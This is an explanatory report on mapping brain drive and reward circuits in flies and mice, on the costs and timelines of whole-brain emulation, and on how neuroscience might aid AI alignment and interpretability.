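- a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies.

| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a pilot map of about 10 cubic millimetres |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and major neurotransmitters |
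| 3 | Labelled reward circuits and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species, and an event where alignment researchers look for steering circuits |
| 5 | Final datasets and a facility open to outside users |

The published schedule gives no date for the female mouse.

Marblestone and Payne want to map several species so that researchers can see which circuits stay the same and which vary with social behaviour. They argue that the government should pay because the maps would be free for everyone, so no company could capture most of the benefit. They also expect the maps to help research on autism, depression and other disorders.

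The budget allows $30 million per brain, which matches the price Marblestone and Payne expect in the near future but is less than a third of the $100 million at the bottom of Zanichelli and colleagues' range for a mouse programme. Reaching the $30 million price depends on methods like E11 Bio's, which nobody has yet used to map a whole brain. Payne and Marblestone have a stake in those methods, since Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that launched it.

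Mice and naked mole-rats differ in much more than their social lives, so a difference in their wiring might have nothing to do with cooperation. With only one animal from most species, researchers also couldn't tell differences between species from differences between individuals. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests comparing related species with different social instincts. Comparing a prairie vole with a meadow vole, a close relative that doesn't usually form lasting pairs, would be a better test than comparing it with a mouse.

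The proposal presents the maps as a template for putting social circuits into frontier AI models. This goes further than Byrnes's theory, which concerns a kind of AI that does not yet exist. It also goes further than Marblestone's own essay, which warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

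## What is known about drive and reward circuits so far?

Byrnes's proposal depends on working out how innate circuits compute rewards. Researchers have come closest in the fly's mushroom body, where the fly learns which odours predict something good or bad. They know which neurons deliver the reward signal there, and many of the neurons that drive those neurons. But nobody seems to have turned such a circuit, in any animal, into a formula that predicts the reward.

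### How a fly learns from sugar

A Kenyon cell, the main type of neuron in the mushroom body, fires only when several of its odour inputs are active at once, so each odour activates a small share of these cells. Their axons run in parallel bundles past the output neurons, which push the fly towards or away from an odour. *The neuronal architecture of the mushroom body* divides these bundles into 15 compartments, each with its own output neurons and its own dopamine neurons, whose signals drive learning.

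When a Kenyon cell is active and dopamine arrives in a compartment, that cell's synapses onto the compartment's output neurons generally weaken. Li, Lindsey and colleagues (2020), in *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function*, describe this rule in words. A simple equation for it is:

Δw = −η × k × d

Here w is the strength of the synapse, k is the activity of the Kenyon cell, d is the amount of dopamine in the compartment, and η sets how fast the fly learns.

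Suppose an odour activates 100 Kenyon cells. Each has two synapses of strength 1, one onto an output neuron that promotes approach and one onto an output neuron that promotes avoidance. Both output neurons receive 100 units of input, so the fly has no preference. Now the fly tastes sugar while it smells the odour, and the sugar releases dopamine in the avoidance neuron's compartment. If k and d are both 1 and η is 0.5, each of the 100 active synapses there weakens to 0.5. The next time the fly smells the odour, the avoidance neuron receives only 50 units while the approach neuron still receives 100, so the fly approaches.

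The lesson barely changes the response to other odours. If a second odour shares five of its 100 Kenyon cells with the first, its cells would still send 97.5 units to the avoidance neuron.

In real flies, different dopamine neurons follow different learning rules, in some cases because they release a second transmitter. A fall in dopamine can also act as a reward. *Suppression of Dopamine Neurons Mediates Reward* reports that sugar reduces the activity of a group of dopamine neurons called PAM-γ3, and that activating the same group teaches flies to avoid an odour.

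### What drives the dopamine neurons

In the equation, d is the teaching signal. To learn how the fly computes it, researchers have to find out what drives the dopamine neurons. *Input Connectivity Reveals Additional Heterogeneity of Dopaminergic Reinforcement in Drosophila* (Otto, Pleijzier and colleagues, 2020) traced 821 neurons that connect to three groups of these neurons, using the same images as FlyWire. Tracing by hand was slow, so the paper covers between 45% and 97% of the inputs.

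One group, the 20 dopamine neurons of the γ5 compartment, helps the fly learn about sugar. About 35% of their input comes from neurons that probably carry taste signals, and another 20% or so comes from neurons linked to the lateral horn, a second area that receives odour signals. Of the 275 traced inputs to PPL1-γ1pedc, a neuron that signals punishment, 168 connected to neither of the other groups. The reward and punishment neurons thus get their input from mostly separate sources, although 44 neurons connected to all three groups.

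To test what these inputs do, Otto and colleagues used light to activate particular neurons in 49 lines of flies while the flies smelled an odour. Some lines learned to like the odour and others to avoid it, and for several kinds of input the result was consistent with the wiring. They also blocked one group of probable taste neurons while training flies to associate an odour with sugar, and the flies showed no memory of the pairing thirty minutes later. This is good evidence that the sugar signal passes through those neurons.

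What a fly has learned also affects the signal. Li and colleagues found that 99 of the 150 dopamine neurons in the mainly reward-related cluster receive direct input from the mushroom body's own output neurons, as do all five in the punishment cluster. This feedback helps flies unlearn. If an odour that used to predict an electric shock arrives without one, an output neuron activates dopamine neurons in γ5, and the bad memory fades. The fly seems to treat the absence of an expected punishment as a kind of reward. Only three of the 20 γ5 neurons receive feedback from that output neuron.

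The fly's dopamine neurons seem to receive information about both innate rewards and the fly's own predictions, which complicates any attempt to copy the circuit. In reinforcement learning, programmers usually write the reward function separately from the learner's predictions, and the learning algorithm compares the two. A recording of the dopamine neurons' activity would show the teaching signal, but researchers would still have to separate the innate reward from the fly's predictions.

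The fly has more than one reward signal. *Remembering Components of Food in Drosophila* explains that separate dopamine neurons respond to the sweet taste of sugar and to its energy value. Li and colleagues sorted the mushroom body's dopamine neurons by their inputs into about 40 groups that may have different functions. A faithful copy would need a list of numbers, each training a different part of the learner, instead of one score.

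Fly larvae have a much simpler version, in which only eight dopamine neurons reach the mushroom body. According to *Four individually identified paired dopamine neurons signal taste punishment in larval Drosophila* (2025), four of them signal sugar rewards, and the other four each signal a different aspect of punishment. One of the punishment neurons, DAN-g1, is especially important for learning from salt.

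### Courtship and aggression

Males and females often respond differently to the same signal, so comparing their brains can show where an innate drive lies. About 500 cell types in the fly brain differ in shape between the sexes or occur in only one sex. They make up just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain and less than 3% in the female, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), a statement from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that helped lead the project.

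More neurons differ in their connections, about 12% in males and 4% in females. The 2025 preprint about the male fly gave 18% and 8%, so these estimates probably depend a good deal on how researchers decide that a connection differs. Sex-specific types are more evenly split in the nerve cord, where *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment* reports 205 male-only and 190 female-only types of interneuron, the neurons that lie wholly within the cord.

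Berg and colleagues found few differences between the sexes near the senses and muscles, and many in the regions between them. For example, both sexes have vpoEN neurons, which respond to a male's courtship song. In females, these neurons excite a descending neuron that opens the vaginal plate for mating. Males lack that descending neuron, and their vpoEN neurons connect instead to a type of P1 neuron, which promotes courtship and aggression. The same song can therefore trigger different behaviour in males and females.

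The map also helped explain an earlier result. Experiments had suggested that song-detecting neurons called vPN1 excite P1 neurons, but vPN1 neurons probably release GABA, which inhibits other neurons. Berg and colleagues found that vPN1 neurons inhibit a group of neurons called mAL, which in turn inhibit P1. Song would then excite P1 neurons by reducing mAL's inhibition of them.

*Networks of sexually dimorphic neurons that regulate social behaviors in Drosophila* (Rubin, Managan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the P1 neurons and their close relatives, pC1x, into 48 cell types. The researchers bred flies in which they could control particular types, and found that these types have distinct roles in the sounds flies make and in how males treat each other.

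Other experiments show how closely courtship and fighting are linked:

- In *P1 interneurons promote a persistent internal state that enhances inter-male aggression*, weak activation of P1 neurons made males attack, while stronger activation made them extend a wing, as they do to sing. With high-frequency stimulation, they extended their wings while the light was on and attacked after it went off.
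- *Sex-specific behavioral feedback modulates sensorimotor processing and drives flexible social behavior* (2026) describes tests on pairs of deafened males. After activation of pC1x neurons, 90% of their interactions were at the other fly's tail. After activation of a P1 subset called P1a, 68% were at the head.
- Schretter, Aso and colleagues (2020), in *Cell types and neuronal circuitry underlying female aggression in Drosophila*, made females more aggressive by activating neurons called aIPg, and less aggressive by inactivating them.

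These experiments identify circuits that control behaviour, but they don't show what a fly finds rewarding. Berg and colleagues saw no obvious sex differences in the odour signals that reach the mushroom body, but they report "notable changes" in its dopamine reward and punishment signals and plan to give details in another paper. If the details confirm this, the two sexes may learn in much the same way but from different rewards, which would fit Byrnes's division between learning and steering.

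### From taste to swallowing

Flies have taste sensors on their legs, wings and mouthparts and inside their throats. A companion study to the male map traced all of them, along with 24 types of motor neuron involved in feeding. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *The blueprint for taste* (2026), the main finding is that signals for good tastes tend to converge deeper in the brain, as do signals for bad ones, but the circuit preserves information about where the taste came from. A good taste on the leg can stop the fly walking, while one in the throat can regulate swallowing.

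The wiring also suggests that inhibition holds back the fly's feeding neurons until an attractive taste is strong enough to overcome it, and that a slower pathway then keeps the feeding movement going. Some throat neurons connect to cells that produce insulin, which could explain how taste prepares the body for food before digestion begins. The researchers inferred these functions from the wiring and describe the map as a tool for generating hypotheses.

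### How hunger changes a fixed circuit

A hungry fly responds more strongly to sugar than a fed one, even if their wiring is identical. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* follows the signal from the sugar-sensing neurons through three layers of neurons to the muscles of the proboscis. Hunger amplifies the signal at some neurons in the first layer. In the simplest model, the response is g × s, where s is the taste signal and g rises with hunger, so doubling g has the same effect as doubling s. A connectome can show the signal's path but not the value of g.

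The punishment neuron PPL1-γ1pedc also has two roles. It makes flies learn to avoid odours that come with shocks, heat or bitter tastes, and it helps determine whether a fly acts on a memory of sugar, depending on how hungry the fly is. Otto and colleagues found that the neuron's inputs cluster on four separate branches, which may help keep these roles separate.

Social states can last too. After researchers briefly activated a male's P1 neurons, he remained more aggressive for minutes, even if he met no other fly in the meantime. Mating increases females' appetite for protein, and the Champalimaud group hopes the maps will help to explain how. Wiring alone may not explain how neurons behave. Berg and colleagues cite one type of neuron that fires at different rates in males and females, although its connections show no sex difference.

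### What researchers know about mice

The hypothalamus and brainstem are more relevant to human drives than any part of a fly's brain, but researchers know their circuits in much less detail than the fly's. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on living animals, in which researchers identify a type of neuron by its active genes, then activate, silence or kill those neurons and watch what the animal does.

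Hunger is one of the best-studied drives. Neurons in the hypothalamus that make a peptide called AgRP become more active when a mouse lacks food, and activating them makes even a well-fed mouse eat. Chen and Macosko list rodent experiments in which stimulating other groups of cells produced thirst, a feeling of suffocation, itching, nausea, or a state resembling social isolation. The last result suggests that the need for company, like hunger, has its own neurons.

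In mice, researchers have narrowed the search for neurons involved in aggression to about 2,000 on each side of the hypothalamus. Researchers had long known that electrically stimulating this area makes cats and rodents attack. According to the P1 study, the same neurons in mice also play a role in mating, a parallel with the fly's P1 neurons.

Parenting shows a similar overlap. Virgin female mice usually care for pups, but virgin males often kill them. Berg and colleagues cite work that traced both behaviours to one population of inhibitory neurons, which differs between the sexes. These neurons lie in the medial amygdala, so a map of only the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss part of the circuit for this drive.

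Stimulating a group of neurons shows what they can cause, but a reward function also has to specify what normally activates them. For example, a lonely mouse might be responding to the absence of touch, smell or sound, or to some combination. Researchers can record the neurons while removing one cue at a time, and can trace which regions send axons to them. But without a synapse-level map, they can't follow every route from the senses or see which learned signals from the cortex reach the same cells. The largest mouse maps so far cover the cortex. Berg and colleagues say that mapping the entire circuit for a behaviour like parenting is intractable in rodents.

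Zebrafish may provide the first such map of a vertebrate's hypothalamus, because a larva's whole brain fits in one dataset. Januszewski and Jain write that an upcoming map will combine the brain's wiring with the molecular types of its neurons. Their team has released a preliminary dataset, Fish Fire&Wire, with both activity and structure from the same larva, but a fully proofread map is not yet available. The finished map will probably reveal more about hunger than about social needs, because zebrafish this young do not yet seek company as older fish do.

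### From a circuit to a reward function

Copying a drive would require more than a list of neurons. The table lists the main steps and how far researchers have got with two examples.

| Step | Sugar reward in flies | Social drives in mice |
|---|---|---|
| Find the neurons that signal the reward or drive | Done | Done for some drives |
| Trace their inputs at the level of synapses | Mostly done | Not done |
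| Measure the sign and strength of each input | Done for a few | Done for a few |
| Measure how hunger, hormones or experience change the signal | Partly done | Partly done |
| Write a formula and test its predictions in living animals | Not done | Not done |
| Give an AI equivalent inputs and train it on the result | Not done | Not done |

For one group of sugar neurons, the formula might look like this:

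d = g(h) × s + f(m)

Here s is sweetness, h is hunger and m is the activity of the mushroom body's output neurons. The experiments support including all three, but nobody has measured the functions g and f across their full range, and the two terms may not combine by simple addition. To test a formula, researchers could fit it to some combinations of taste, hunger and memory, then see whether it predicts the dopamine signal for other combinations.

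The last step is harder for social drives than for sugar. A programmer could replace sweetness with any measurable quantity, such as a robot's battery charge, but a male fly recognises a female partly by pheromones, which have no natural equivalent in an AI.

### How much would carry over to people?

The circuit's general design is probably what carries over best from flies to vertebrates. Li and colleagues describe the mushroom body as strikingly similar to the vertebrate cerebellum, which also combines a large array of similar cells with separate teaching signals. The larval study reports a resemblance to the mammalian basal ganglia and suggests that there may be only a few efficient ways to build such a circuit. Flies are therefore good for studying how innate signals train a learning system and how learned signals feed back into the reward. That feedback is especially relevant to people,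 whose social feelings depend heavily on what they have learned about others.

The drives themselves are less likely to carry over. Flies court and fight, but there is little reason to think they feel sympathy or want approval, the two drives that interest Byrnes most. *Sex-determining genes distinctly regulate courtship capability and target preference* notes that sex differences in flies depend on two genes, *doublesex* and *fruitless*, instead of sex hormones.

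Mice are a better guide because they have the same main divisions of the hypothalamus and many of the same hormones. Chen and Macosko cite human case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made patients feel despair or shame, or become extremely generous. These cases suggest where to look for human social drives. But they involve individual patients, and an electrode affects many kinds of cells at once, so they don't show which neurons produce those drives or whether mice have the same ones.

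Nobody seems to have trained an AI system with a reward function taken from a mapped drive circuit. In the nearest attempts, simulated flies learned to avoid an odour, but the researchers supplied the punishment signal themselves and so skipped the part of the brain that determines what counts as a punishment. The fly larva would be a practical animal for trying to derive a reward function from the circuit, because its connectome is complete and a formula would have to predict the signals of only eight dopamine neurons.

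## If emulation comes too late, what else could this work do for AI alignment?

Emulation of a human brain will probably arrive long after AGI, so most of its value for alignment would have to come from the research leading up to it. Schons gives rough dates and costs for emulating brains of three sizes. His mouse and human figures assume that researchers first succeed with a small brain.

| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | Possible overrun |
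|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 years, 10 times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20–50 years, 10 times the cost |

Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. A generic human emulation would not have a particular person's memories or character, so nobody could use it to copy someone they trust.

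AGI forecasts are much nearer. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, will arrive before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*). METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

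METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they are weaker evidence about how well AI can do laboratory biology. But even if AGI came 15 years later than Legg predicts, it would still come before Schons's date for a human emulation.

### How long would emulation take after AGI?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates how quickly AGI could produce an emulation. Its author used Claude for many of the calculations and describes them as rough. The memo assumes that AGI would do all the tracing, proofreading and experimental design, which leaves three slow physical steps:

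- **Learning how neurons work (3–12 months).** Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. Researchers would need at least two batches, one to derive the rules by which neurons respond and change, and one to check them.
- **Testing on a mouse (2–4 months).** They would scan a mouse's brain, emulate it and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's.
- **Scanning a person (2–4 months).**

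Each step depends on the one before, so together they take 7–20 months. The author puts the most optimistic total at about six months and thinks more than a year is more realistic. Scanning destroys the brain, so if researchers later found that they had missed an important molecule, they could not scan the same brain again.

The author estimates that the human scan would cost about $4 billion. The estimate assumes that a light-sheet microscope 56 times as fast as LICONN's could match LICONN's detail, which nobody has shown. About 16,000 such microscopes, at up to $250,000 each, could scan a brain in a year. Finishing in three months would take four times as many.

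The hardest part of brain emulation may be learning how synapses change over hours and days. Researchers can't image the same synapse twice in full detail, because the best methods destroy the tissue. Small errors could matter a lot. Antidepressants, tranquillisers and lack of sleep all affect the molecules involved in learning, and they change people's moods and memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore think coherently but develop a different personality. One estimate is that a million measurements of single neurons would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

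### What would an emulated person cost to run?

The memo's estimate depends mainly on memory. The computer has to store the strength and recent history of every synapse, which takes 1 to 3.5 petabytes, depending on how many weak synapses it can leave out. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so emulating one person would take 10,000–40,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000–80,000 an hour.

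The emulation might run up to five times as fast as a living person. At the memo's central figure of $40,000 an hour, each hour of the person's work would cost $8,000–40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Chips with more memory would reduce the number needed, but the emulation would still cost more than the professional even if the price fell tenfold.

Cost alone doesn't rule out using emulations for a few important decisions. Having ten emulated people deliberate for 40 hours would cost about $16 million, which a government could afford. But ten living people could do the same work for about $80,000, so the government would need a reason to prefer the emulations. The memo's author doubts there is one. Researchers can inspect and test a language model much more thoroughly than a person, and even a trustworthy person might change after being emulated.

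### What would $100 million buy now?

According to the memo, spending an extra $100 million on emulation research before AGI would save about 0.3 months after AGI. The author gets this figure by multiplying a guess at how much time all such research would save by a guess at the share of that research the extra money would pay for.

| AGI arrives in | Months saved by the whole field | Share due to the extra $100 million | Months saved by the $100 million |
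|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 2 | 15% | 0.3 |
| 20 years | 3 | 3% | 0.1 |

The author thinks emulations could only matter if the world paused AI development until they were ready. Suppose the pause has a chance h of collapsing each month and an emulation takes T months. Saving Δ months then raises the chance of finishing in time by about

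hΔe^(−hT)

This gain is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), or 0.9% with Δ = 0.3 and T = 12. The author uses 0.3%, because the pause is unlikely to have the ideal length, then multiplies by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that a pause is possible. If having emulations in time cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points, $100 million would reduce that risk by about three in a million.

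The formula is sound, but the accuracy of its result depends on guesses. The weakest guess is the number of months saved by the whole field, because the author does not derive it from any list of tasks that could be finished early.

### Could emulation still come in time?

Much larger funding could prove the memo wrong. Its author accepts that spending hundreds of billions of dollars, as the AI industry does, would bring emulation closer. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a debate about one ambitious programme, proposed by David Dalrymple, who had earlier tried to reverse-engineer the worm's nervous system. But the field is very small, and new laboratories take years to build and staff, so even unlimited money might not help much if Legg is right about 2028.

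AI could also do more of the neuroscience before it reaches AGI. PATHFINDER has already reduced the work of proofreading, and better simulations could replace some experiments. Schons doubts that such gains would multiply across dozens of interdependent steps, many of them limited by chemistry. An AI good enough to speed up all of neuroscience would also probably speed up AI research, so emulation would become more likely to arrive before AGI only if AI became unusually good at biology first.

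The case for emulation is strongest if AI development pauses for a long time. The memo's calculation assumes that AGI already exists and can do the research during the pause. If governments stopped AI development before AGI, human scientists would have to do most of the work, and AGI would not make their earlier results obsolete. If emulation then took 20 years, and spending $100 million now shortened that by one year, the same formula would give a gain of 1.8% in the best case, twice the memo's figure, but the pause would have to last about 20 years.

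### Uses that need no emulation

The memo's author points out that anything neuroscience reveals about reward or human values would be available long before a finished emulation. *Digital people could make AI safer* similarly says that brain–computer interfaces might help with alignment well before anyone could emulate a brain.

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) give the fullest list of such ideas in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They assess eight proposals, including detailed brain simulation, and say that many are still at a very early stage. Four could help without an emulation: copying the brain's robust perception, training AI on brain recordings, working out what the brain optimises, and sharing methods with researchers who study how AI models work internally. Several of the authors work on the tools these proposals need, so they have some reason to be optimistic, but they also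 report unfavourable results.

### Can AI copy the brain's robust perception?

A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave. Animals are much harder to fool, and an AI might gain some of their resistance from a digital twin, a model that reproduces how an animal's visual system responds. One such twin was built from the MICrONS mouse.

Recording enough data for a twin looks feasible. Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies and found that a twin's accuracy rises with recording time t roughly as

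accuracy = σ(a log t + c)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a and c depend on the brain area. To predict 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses, researchers would need about 3 hours of recordings from a macaque's primary visual cortex or 8 hours from a mouse's. A later stage of the macaque's visual system would take 26 hours. These estimates apply to images similar to those used in training.

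The harder step is to transfer the brain's robustness to an AI. Several groups have trained image classifiers both to label pictures and to match the activity of recorded neurons. In four studies, this raised accuracy by 9–37% on images that were distorted or altered to fool the classifier. But the comparison was with ordinary classifiers, not ones trained to resist such attacks.

Mineault and colleagues made that comparison in a toy task, using a robust artificial network as a substitute for the brain. With the smallest training set, an ordinary network classified 45% of attacked examples correctly. A network that also matched the robust network's internal activity got 62% right, but one trained directly on attacked examples got 68%. Using both methods added at most one point, and doubling the computing power might give the same gain. In a second task, the benefit of matching shrank and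 then disappeared as the activity became noisier, which is a problem because brain recordings are noisy.

Wang and colleagues scored their 2025 digital twin of the mouse visual cortex on how well it predicted neurons' activity, not on whether it resisted attacks. The classifiers in the earlier studies were small research models. Today's leading systems are language models, which people often attack with words, and recordings from a mouse's visual cortex seem unlikely to help them resist such attacks.

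### Training on brain recordings

Developers train language models on human writing and people's ratings of answers. Brain recordings might add information about how a person reached an answer. They could be most useful when people can't explain their judgement, or when their words differ from what they intend.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning a model on brain recordings can improve it. In one study, researchers used fMRI recordings of people listening to stories to fine-tune three families of speech models, including OpenAI's Whisper. The models then relied less on low-level features of sound and did better at tasks that depend on meaning. This was an academic experiment, though, and better speech recognition doesn't make a model's goals safer. Another group fine-tuned language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues suggest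 that the dataset may have been too small.

Brain recordings also cost more than data on what people say and do, and current decoders extract less information per second from them than speech carries. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of human behaviour at no more than 10. The best systems that decode speech from electrodes in the brain reach about 13 bits a second, and decoding text from fMRI reaches about 7. Electrodes require surgery and fMRI requires an expensive scanner, whereas thousands of people can answer questions online.

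Brain data could help even if it carries less information than text, because ten bits about a hidden intention could be more useful than a thousand bits of ordinary text. To show that it does help, researchers would need to find a safety problem that brain data solves better than asking people. They would also need long recordings. Mineault and colleagues recommend at least tens of hours per person, and one project has recorded people watching about 50 hours of the sitcom *Friends*.

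Better recording methods would help this proposal, but connectomes would contribute little, because the data have to show what living people are thinking.

### Inferring what the brain optimises

Developers train a neural network to reduce a loss function, a measure of how badly it is doing. If researchers could identify the brain's loss functions, they might be able to give an AI similar goals. One way to look for them is to train networks on different tasks and see which network's activity best matches recorded brain activity.

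So far this method has trouble telling the candidates apart. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and another trained to translate German into English predicted equally well how English speakers' brains responded to podcasts. Yet most of those listeners had presumably never learned to translate German. Scores on Brain-Score, a set of tests that compares artificial networks with visual areas of the brain, have barely improved in six years, although image-recognition models have advanced a lot.

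Another approach infers a reward function from an animal's behaviour. It has a similar weakness, because many reward functions can explain the same choices, and it usually has to assume that the animal chooses rationally.

Dopamine recordings may offer a more direct route. In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal how much better things went than expected:

δ = r + γV_next − V_now

Here δ is the dopamine signal, r is the reward, V_now and V_next are the rewards the animal expects before and after an event, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Rearranging gives r = δ + V_now − γV_next. Suppose an animal fully expects a reward of 1 and nothing after it. When the reward arrives, δ is 0, V_now is 1 and V_next is 0, so r = 1. Someone who looked only at the dopamine would conclude that there had been no reward, so researchers have to measure the animal's expectations too. Real dopamine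 neurons also differ from one another in ways this equation ignores.

Songbirds show why the effort might be worthwhile. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons become more active when a note sounds better than expected and less active when it sounds worse. The bird turns a standard it learned from another animal into an internal reward, which is roughly what people would want from an AI that learns human values. But copying a song is much simpler than learning to be honest, and the bird's standard is a fixed memory.

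The proposal to map innate drive circuits is meant to avoid some of these problems by tracing where rewards come from. Nobody seems to have tested either that proposal or a loss function inferred from a brain as a way to make a leading AI model safer.

### Can neuroscience help people understand AI models?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, partly to detect deception or hidden goals. Neuroscience has had its clearest influence on alignment here so far. For example, researchers studying an image-recognition network found units that responded to curves. They measured how each unit's response changed with a curve's angle and curvature, much as neuroscientists do with cells in the visual cortex. They then built a circuit by hand that reproduced the main results, which is a stronger test than showing which images a unit responds to most strongly.

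Language models are harder to explain because most of their units respond to several unrelated concepts. Estimates of the share of units that represent a single concept range from 0% to 35%. Sparse autoencoders address this by describing a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The idea is closely related to sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed to explain the visual cortex. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used sparse autoencoders to study their own language models, so an idea from neuroscience has reached frontier developers.

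However, these methods came mostly from recordings of neurons and theories about neurons, not from connectomes, so a better wiring diagram of the fly would not necessarily improve them.

Researchers could instead use the fly, whose brain map is nearly complete, to test interpretability methods. They could apply a method to a network built from the map, predict what an unfamiliar neuron does, then switch that neuron on in a living fly to check the prediction. Seung's successful prediction about Dm3 neurons shows that researchers can sometimes infer a neuron's function from its wiring.

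The fly models also illustrate mistakes that interpretability researchers need to avoid. The visual models did the same task almost equally well but worked in different ways, so good performance does not reveal the mechanism. The simulated flies navigated even with shuffled wiring, so researchers should try replacing parts of a system before deciding where its behaviour comes from.

AI models have a big advantage over the fly as objects of study because researchers know every connection strength and can change any of them. Mineault and colleagues note that neuroscientists have much cruder tools. Researchers can also test their methods on small AI models they have built and already understand. The fly is most useful for checking whether a method works on a large network that nobody designed. If the method fails, though, the cause could be either the method itself or the missing data on synapse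 strengths.

### Could this research speed up AI?

Work that helps people understand brains might also help them build more capable AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a complete emulation would be very valuable but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would be bad, because AI developers could use the partial results. A research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

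The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Its author lists 20 major advances in AI and finds that neuroscience strongly influenced two: the neural network and the convolutional network, an image-processing design from 1989. The author guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3% of current AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, or 0.8 days. With lower and higher guesses, the result ranges from 0.2 to 4 days.

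This calculation assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI about as much as an average dollar of relevant neuroscience. If it helped ten times as much, the central estimate would be eight days and the high estimate 40. The memo does allow for a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience breakthrough that speeds up AI by five years. But the estimates are averages over uneven outcomes, in which most programmes would make no difference and one might make a large difference.

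The MICrONS programme tried to improve machine learning by studying the cortex, but its lasting result was a map. This outcome fits Byrnes's view that maps of the cortex reveal little about how the brain learns.

Research on how synapses change is riskier by the same reasoning, since it could reveal the brain's learning algorithm. The memo describes this research as the most valuable kind of early investment in emulation. A funder who shares Byrnes's wish to delay that discovery would do better to support maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though those maps would do less to make emulation possible.
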